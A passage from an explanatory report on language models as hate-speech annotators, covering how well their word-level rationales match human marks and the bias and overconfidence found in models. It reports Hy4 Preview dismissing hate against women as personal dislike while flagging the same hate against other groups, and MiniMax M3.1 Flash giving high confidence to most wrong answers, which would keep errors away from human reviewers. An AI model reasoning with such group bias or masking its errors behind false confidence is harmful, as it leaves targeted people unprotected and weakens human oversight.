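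| Mistral | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

People marked just under four words per English text, so an overlap of 0.46 means that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on roughly two words when each marked four. In one Hindi comment, all the language models found the word for "dogs" but missed the expressions for taking offence and barking, which are also insulting in Hindi. In Telugu, all three language models matched the human marks less well than LIME did, probably because automatically converting the texts from Latin script introduced errors. All three language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

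Matching human rationales more closely would not by itself reduce overreaction, because those rationales often include the name of the group. To replace a reviewer's corrections, a language model would have to mark the words that a particular classifier should not have relied on.

Reasons from language models can also be biased. Wang and Song compared the reasons models gave for the same hateful sentence about different groups. Hy4 Preview missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it called that version personal or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a protected group in a version about another group. For example, it called disdain for "these women" a personal dislike and disdain for "these trans people" hate speech. A classifier trained on such reasons could learn to make the same distinction.

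Clearer instructions can introduce new errors. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that did not mention immigration status, Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants. The gap between its error rate on sentences about immigrants and on the same sentences about others rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Language models also often disagree on the same content, according to research reviewed in *xList-Hate* (2026), so the choice of model partly determines which words get corrected. Sachdeva and Boudol caution that language models may not annotate hate speech well even when they are highly accurate on benchmarks.

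A site could let a language model handle most texts and send only the doubtful ones to people. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's test, confidence separated right from wrong answers well for GLM-5.3-Flash, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. Confidence in wrong answers was also no lower for sentences about women than for sentences about other groups, so the people checking doubtful cases would not be especially likely to see the hate against women that the models missed.
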